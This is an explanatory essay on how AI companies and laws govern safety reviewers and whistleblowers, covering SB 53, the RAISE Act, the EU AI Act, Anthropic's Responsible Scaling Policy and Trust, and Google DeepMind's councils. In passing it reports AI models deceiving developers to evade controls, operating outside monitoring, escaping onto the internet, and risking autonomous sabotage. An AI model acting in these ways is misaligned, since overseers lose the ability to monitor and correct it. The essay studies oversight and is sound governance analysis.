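California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains its provisions for employees of AI companies. Kodama and Chen both work at METR, which has a stake in such employees being able to talk, but their guide quotes the law's text at length.

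The law covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. It gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. An embedded reviewer who tests models for hacking ability would almost certainly qualify. Korbak and Balesni, who investigated a loss of control, probably would too. Whether Wang would qualify depends on what her programme work involved. An outside contractor hired to attack a model before release would not qualify, because a contractor is not an employee.

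A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

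The employee must also tell someone on the law's list: California's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include METR, Redwood, newspapers or the public.

The reviewer who found that a new model would help a user break into hospital computers shows how the conditions combine.

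| Disclosure | Does SB 53's special protection apply? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer tells the manager that such an attack could kill more than 50 patients | Yes, if the belief is reasonable |
| The reviewer tells the attorney general the same | Yes, on the same condition |
| The reviewer tells METR or a reporter | No |
| The reviewer warns the manager that the model flatters lonely users | Probably not, unless the company has broken its framework |
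| A salesperson tells a manager that the company skipped a test its framework requires | No, but California's general law probably applies |

The general law in the last row is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking a federal, state or local law and who tells the government, a supervisor or a colleague able to investigate. It applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, as it is for safety reviewers. Because SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding, section 1102.5 also protects employees well outside the safety team who report departures from that framework. Beiermeister's warnings about adult mode would probably not have met SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk, but her warnings about child exploitation could have come under section 1102.5 if she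 reasonably believed that the safeguards fell short of what the law requires.

SB 53 offers Korbak and Balesni little help if OpenAI dismissed them for their chats with Greenblatt, because Greenblatt was not among the recipients the law covers. They would have a much better claim if they had also told their managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor dangerous models, and OpenAI dismissed them for that.

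A court would then have to decide between the two motives, and SB 53 favours the employee. Once the employee shows that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI could meet this test by showing, for instance, that it had dismissed other people for using disappearing messages at work. Citing a breach of trust would not be enough. The law also lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins.

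SB 53 also prohibits contracts and policies that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. In 2024 a group of whistleblowers had told the SEC that OpenAI used illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements were stifling reports to regulators.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response.

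At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it. This gives a reviewer a route to the board without a manager's permission. Jordan Mintz had no such route at Enron, and GM's junior lawyers never thought they had one. The reports also give directors a source of information about risks other than the executives they supervise.

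Reporting under SB 53 can be slow. If a reviewer files a report a week before a launch, the directors may not read it until nearly three months after customers get the model. A company could forward urgent reports the same day, but SB 53 does not require that. Anonymity is also hard to protect on a small team. If only three people have seen a test result and one of them argued about it in a recent meeting, the manager will be able to tell who filed the report.

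### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed by California's SB 53, and to publish more detailed safety frameworks, but is otherwise quite similar to SB 53, according to Kodama and Chen. One significant difference is that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law. That section protects current and former employees who tell a supervisor or public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger need not be catastrophic, so section 740 could cover harms that SB 53 leaves out. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

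European law gives employees an even wider choice of whom to tell. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and employees whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. They may report inside the company or directly to an authority, and the European AI Office has an online tool for this. The directive also protects employees who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in Dublin could therefore have more protection when speaking to a journalist than one doing the same work in San Francisco.

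Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk, not to retaliate against those who inform the authorities, and to remind workers of their protections every year. They commit to keeping risk staff independent and giving them incentives to estimate risk correctly. This last commitment addresses capture directly, whereas whistleblower law mostly helps once a dispute has begun. But the code lets each company decide who sets a reviewer's bonus.

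The United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees when Kodama and Chen published their guide in January 2026. Senator Grassley had introduced a bill to create one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members had introduced a matching bill. The Act would protect people who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety, and let them complain to the Labor Department and then go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights. The bill would cover dangers below SB 53's 50-person threshold and employees in every state, but it was still awaiting a vote that January.

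### Permission and obligation

All these laws protect a person who chooses to speak. AI company employees have mostly asked for this kind of protection. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Part 205, the SEC's rule for securities lawyers, instead requires them to report, and to go to the directors if the first response is inadequate.

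An escalation duty would require AI safety staff to take a concern further when executives give an unsatisfactory answer. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring were told that the tests had to move fast. The law allowed them to take the matter further, if their concern met its conditions, but did not require it. Most people stop at that point, because going over an executive's head looks like an accusation. Under a duty like Part 205's, they would have had to decide whether "we need to ship" was an adequate response to a report of unmonitored models. It plainly was not, so the next step would have been to go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

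The duty would also give objectors some protection, as Part 205 may do for lawyers. Dismissing an engineer a month after they filed a required report would look worse to a court and to colleagues than dismissing someone who had volunteered a complaint. The duty could also help people like GM's junior lawyers and Boeing's delegates, who raised questions with colleagues and then thought they had done their part.

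Legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to raise concerns may work best together. In the earlier example of the employee with unvested stock, objecting had an expected cost of $140,000 and silence one of $30,000. Suppose a whistleblower law gives the employee an even chance of recovering everything lost through dismissal. The expected cost of objecting falls to $70,000, still more than the $30,000 for silence. Suppose instead that a duty raises the chance of blame for silence from 2 percent to 5 percent. The expected cost of silence rises to $75,000, still less than the $140,000 for objecting. With both in place, objecting costs $70,000 and silence $75,000, so the employee speaks up. I invented these figures and chose them to come out close, but with any figures, protection lowers the expected cost of objecting and a duty raises the expected cost of silence.

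### Objections to an escalation duty

Statutes and court decisions define a securities violation, but there is no equally settled definition of an unsafe model. Two competent reviewers can look at the same test and disagree about whether the model would really help an attacker, and under Part 205's standard there is no duty to report when such disagreement is reasonable. If the duty covered anything "dangerous", honest staff would be unsure what to report, and careless staff could use the vagueness as an excuse for not reporting.

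A narrower duty could apply only to events that few people could dispute. A reviewer would have to escalate if a result crossed a threshold in the company's own framework, if the company skipped a required test, or if an executive rejected a written recommendation to delay. But this duty would not have covered the GPT-4o testers, who had only a feeling that the model was slightly off. A protected right to speak is still better for doubts of that kind.

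Defensive reporting is a more practical worry, because people who fear blame for silence will report everything and directors have limited time. Suppose 200 safety staff each send one report a month, and 10 of the 200 reports describe serious hazards. A committee that can read only 20, chosen at random, will see one serious hazard on average. Someone could sort the reports first, but that person would need to work for the board. If the sorter worked for the executive who wants to launch, that executive could again control what directors see, which the duty to report was meant to prevent. Defining narrowly what must be reported would also keep the number of reports down.

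Hamermesh's worry about lost confidences applies here too, since engineers may not share half-formed suspicions with a reviewer who must pass them on. If the duty covered only recorded events, a reviewer could still hear such suspicions in confidence.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. A state bar can take away a lawyer's licence, and the SEC can bar a lawyer from practising before it. AI safety researchers need no licence, so no professional body could discipline one who kept quiet. Discipline would fall to the employer, which may have preferred the silence, or to a regulator, whose fines on individual employees could drive good people out of the work. The SEC's record is also discouraging, since it has hardly enforced Part 205 even against lawyers, who are licensed.

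The duty could fall on the company instead, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it departs from its own safety framework. If a framework required every rejected recommendation to reach the board before launch, failing to send one would break state law, and any employee who reported the failure to the attorney general would be protected. The fine is small for these companies, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, but a reviewer could still cite the rule when an executive proposes to go ahead. This wouldn't require a licensing body, but a company would have to write the rule into its framework or a legislature would have to require it.

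## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: other ways to assign the release decision

When executives at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, approve an assessment of the risks from its models, they must already send the board their decision and their staff's comments on the assessment, including criticism. However, the board usually receives these after the executives have decided.

### Two signatures

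Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires Anthropic to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who approves decisions to develop or release models. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, ensures that safety work has enough resources, receives reports of breaches, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

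Anthropic's specialists draft a risk assessment and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes that decision alone.

If both must agree, the officer has a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and removes the officer. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

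Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders, took over the post in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. He replaced Sam McCandlish, who was also a co-founder and the chief technology officer.

Kaplan is therefore in a very different position from a junior tester. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares. Since 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company, each co-founder's stake is roughly 1.4 percent, or about $1.4 billion for every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave about $280 million per $100 billion.

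As a co-founder, Kaplan has little reason to fear retaliation from a manager and can raise concerns directly with the chief executive. But he has a great deal to lose if a delay lets a competitor overtake the company. As chief science officer, he also helps lead the research whose results he judges, much as some Boeing engineers approved their own designs for the FAA. The pledge reduces the financial conflict but does not affect the pride people take in work they have led.

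Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses most of the directors, must approve a risk report only when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. That argument is tempting in a race, so it makes sense to require approval from people who are not running the company. But someone has to decide that the comparison played a "major role" in the decision, and the executives are in the best position to avoid that finding by describing their reasoning differently.

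### What reviewers write, and when they write it

Anthropic has sometimes published signed criticism by its own staff. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic released the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. Reviewers who know that the public will read their reviews have a reason to examine the evidence. By contrast, the staff who approved Meta's chatbot rules left little public record of their reasoning.

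A model does not have to pass these reviews before release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every launch. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy does not require outsiders to review that analysis first.

The August 2026 report shows how late an outside opinion can arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but was published on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report,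 and it hopes eventually to have their reviews finished before the board sees the report.

Anthropic had also revised its definition of the automated-research threshold on 8 July, a week before that date. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That is a reasonable aim, and the timing does not prove that the company changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold. Still, a reviewer cannot rely on a threshold in an argument with executives if they can propose a new definition while the tests are under way. The board must approve such changes, which offers some protection.

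Outside reviewers gained more freedom during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or remove passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. For METR's November review, Anthropic could only remove non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

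Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Amodei had explained the need for them a month earlier, conceding that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

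These evaluators' role is closer to NASA's arrangement than anything else at an AI company. They can work beside the people who build the model, but another organisation employs them and decides their careers. Unlike a NASA chief engineer, they cannot force a decision up to a higher level, but they can publish a disagreement, which may embarrass Anthropic weeks later.

The August report also disclosed a failure that Anthropic's controls did not stop for 11 months. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

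Anthropic disclosed this itself, which counts in favour of the reporting system. But the company had a Responsible Scaling Officer throughout those months, and his approval of the models could not protect anyone from a route where the safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's reviewers could not object because they had not noticed the problem, just as OpenAI staff did not know about their models' message board.

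### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy under their own names or anonymously. They can take the complaint to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect whoever made the complaint from retaliation.

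The board receives a quarterly summary of all such reports, including those Anthropic found to be mistaken. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting procedure in March 2026 that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful for people like the junior lawyers at General Motors, who weren't sure their concern was the kind they had to report. AIWI analysed the procedure and found that Anthropic uses an outside tool, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, and that research partners and evaluation organisations also appear to be able to use the channel.

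AIWI also emphasises that the channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the reviewer writes in the risk assessment that a new model will help a user break into hospital computers, Amodei and Kaplan can read it and still approve the release. They would have followed the procedure, so there may be no breach to report. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. OpenAI's published threshold for cyberattacks helped to delay Astra.

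The reviewer could still send comments with the assessment, and Anthropic would have to pass them to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive each risk report unredacted, so some colleagues would know about the dispute, which would make a quiet override difficult. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share the full version with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The company said it was growing and needed to restrict some sensitive information more tightly.

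### From a promise to pause to a set of conditions

Before February 2026, the reviewer could have cited a stronger promise. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels matched to a model's capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

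That promise left some room for judgement. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last before the change, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to a level it judged acceptable in the meantime. Anthropic was also finding its thresholds harder to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

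Two weeks later, version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors do. It argues that one company's pause may not make the world safer, because if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also came to regard fixed lists of future safeguards as too rigid.

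It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on whether a model is "highly capable". This means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
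| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some competitors are careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

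The last row follows from the other three and probably describes the real world best. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and one careless competitor would be enough to rule out the second situation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Some of them presumably took jobs at the company because of those promises. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on what the company does, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

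*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A weaker promise at Anthropic could therefore affect other companies too, if competitors and legislators treat its policy as the standard.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a promise that a company would break under pressure has little value. But the argument is about what is best for the world, and a promise to pause also helps reviewers inside the company. It lets a reviewer say that the safeguards are inadequate and that the rule therefore requires a halt. Under version 3, the reviewer has to persuade two executives that halting is wise when competitors are not halting, and the executives can answer that stopping would only help somebody worse. The reviewer is badly placed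 to dispute that, because they know about the model but not about the competitors' plans.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic held back a model that autumn, although no promise clearly required it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

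Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei is the only person publicly linked to the decision to delay training. Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans together, so Kaplan presumably agreed. Anthropic has not disclosed whether a reviewer asked for the delay, or whether the board or the Trust took part.

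Anthropic cannot have based the delay on a test of the finished model, because pretraining had not begun. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He seems to have compared the state of Anthropic's security and alignment work with what he expected a stronger model to need. He warned that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

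This differs from OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which followed a break-in, a test result and an escape onto the internet. Acting before anything goes wrong is harder, because nobody can point to an event that justifies stopping. But stopping before training is easier than stopping a launch, because staff have not yet spent months on the model.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make a real sacrifice for safety. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's stock-market filing to mean that it would bring in outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. By delaying, the company did more than the filing suggested. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had obvious reasons to impress investors with new models, although he may also have wanted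 to influence the legislation his essay proposed.

The delay is much weaker evidence about reviewers, because a chief executive who wants to slow down needs no one's permission, and the one who started this delay will also decide when security and alignment are good enough to end it. The Financial Times had reported in mid-November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary. Amodei nevertheless presented the delay as voluntary. An April revision of the policy had clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it.

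Another of Amodei's measures could help reviewers more. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The rule is experimental and covers only that internal use, but it gives reviewers two weeks they do not have to ask for, a guarantee that GPT-4o's testers lacked.

The August risk report also described an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to sell. This should not count as a victory for reviewers, since companies build many research models they never intend to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. So far, Anthropic's public record contains a clear example only of the company holding a model back willingly.

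### What the Trust and the founders mean for an appeal

A reviewer who loses the argument with Amodei and Kaplan may want to appeal to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a single share, which gives them this power but pays them nothing.

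The seven co-founders hold another special share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

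If the board had seven seats, the Trust would choose at least four directors, and the founders could choose the other three. If those four agreed with the reviewer, they could outvote the other three and tell Amodei to stop the launch. None of the four would owe their seat to Amodei, and the trustees who could remove them would not gain from selling the model. Public shareholders, who might want a quick release, generally cannot change the result of any vote.

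Anthropic's board is a stronger place to appeal than Enron's board, or the Boeing directors who did not answer Ed Pierson, but reviewers have limited direct access to it. Its chairperson, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff go to a director only with complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives other reports as summaries written by the company, and the policy gives staff no direct way to contact the trustees.

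The Trust can get information without relying entirely on executives. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. However, a review takes weeks, so the trustees would have to learn of a dispute well before the launch.

They would also have to understand it. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research organisation; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Directors with general experience can recognise that an executive has ignored a warning, but they will struggle to judge whether a test was too easy.

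Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive shares that let them vote only on certain matters. If he is right, the outcome of a serious conflict between the trustees and the founders could depend on what the staff thought. That might help a reviewer respected by colleagues, but those colleagues also own stock, and many of them will have worked on the model.

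Kaplan, the officer who approved the release, is also one of seven people who control the founders' share. An employee who appeals against his decision is challenging an owner of the company as well as a senior manager, and this is the hardest part of the structure for a reviewer.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, assigns the decision to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff test models against earlier warning levels to give the company time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body accepts it.

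On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, as the *Columbia* investigators wanted. But the framework does not give a named person or committee the final decision. The February 2025 version listed three examples of bodies that might approve a response when a model reached a warning level: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. It did not identify any of them as able to block a release over Google executives' objections.

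A committee is harder to pressure than a single officer, and no member needs to take all the blame for a delay. But nobody may be able to tell who made a decision, as happened at General Motors. A reviewer at Google DeepMind with an urgent objection needs to know which council will decide and whether the other councils can reopen the matter.

A dispute in 2025 concerned whether the public could check any of this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google called this release experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about safety. Google later disclosed in fuller documentation that the model had reached a warning level for skill in cyberattacks, but not the critical level.

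In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

The label "experimental" put the release in a category with lighter documentation requirements, just as "customer convenience" had lowered the requirements for handling the Cobalt's stalling. Millions of people could use the model before outsiders could see the test results. If a reviewer inside the company had objected, nobody outside would have had the evidence to support them. Google's councils may still have seen full results before the launch, since late publication does not prove late testing.

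### Scores for the written frameworks

Two outside organisations have compared the companies more systematically. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the people who do so, including whether a board committee oversees risk and whether internal audit checks the controls.

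The scores were low, ranging from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A reviewer at such a company has no agreed threshold to cite when a result looks bad.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll. But using outside graders limits the influence of the institute's views on the grades.

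Both assessments rely more on what companies publish than on what companies do. A framework can earn points for an internal audit team that never challenges anyone, while a company gets no credit for managers who listen carefully to their testers unless it has written the practice down. Both assessments came out before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so they cover the previous version.

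## What experiments and other industries show about reviewer independence

A company can promise independent review in its written framework, but the framework can't show whether the reviewers would reach different verdicts if someone else chose or paid them. Researchers have tested this on accountants and on pollution auditors in India, and have compared American banks whose risk officers differed in standing.

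### Judging for one side

The simple rule for when gatekeepers object assumes that they see the problem and then decide whether to speak. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who work for one side of a deal can still judge it accurately when they want to.

In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first helped their own side, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Although they were paid only for accuracy in these valuations, the sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at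 $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their figures by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' value.

Some advisers received a flat fee, while others earned more if their client got a good price or chose to give them future business. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. In another experiment, the researchers paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients, from never meeting them to chatting for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. That made no significant difference either, and the gap between the two sides remained.

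Money and friendship may still matter. Each experiment split only 56 advisers across six conditions, so only a large effect would have shown up. A few minutes of conversation also doesn't reproduce the relationships of Enron's auditors, who went on holiday with Enron's staff. The evidence is stronger that taking a side is enough to bias people who gain nothing from it.

Professionals showed a smaller version of the same bias. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, and the consent form they signed mentioned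 auditor independence and bias, so they had reason to be careful. The experiment had no neutral group, and some of the gap may come from auditors being too strict on the investor's behalf.

The lesson for safety reviewers is more about their roles than their pay. Someone who has spent a month helping a product team argue for a launch should not then judge whether it is safe, because they might sincerely overlook a danger even with a secure job and a bonus for accuracy.

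### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can change how both reviewers and the companies they review behave comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a full audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

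Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test new rules. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new rules for two years.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
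| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 percent again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

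The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Accurate reports put them at the most risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They argue that each part needs the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some checking. If nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. Checking only one reading in five can deter falsification, because an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one measured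 again.

Money and checks work well on people who know they are cheating, such as auditors who write down readings without taking measurements, and less well on people who believe what they write. This may explain the apparent conflict with the laboratory result, in which paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. AI companies probably have more reviewers who believe what they write, so copying Gujarat's rules might bring a smaller improvement. Random assignment could help with sincere bias too, because the reviewer would no longer be working for the team that wants approval.

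An AI company could try a version of this without a new law. A central office would assign testers to products at random and pay them from its own budget, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests unannounced. Random assignment would also stop managers from seeking out reviewers willing to approve their products, a practice one Boeing employee described.

### How senior the reviewer is

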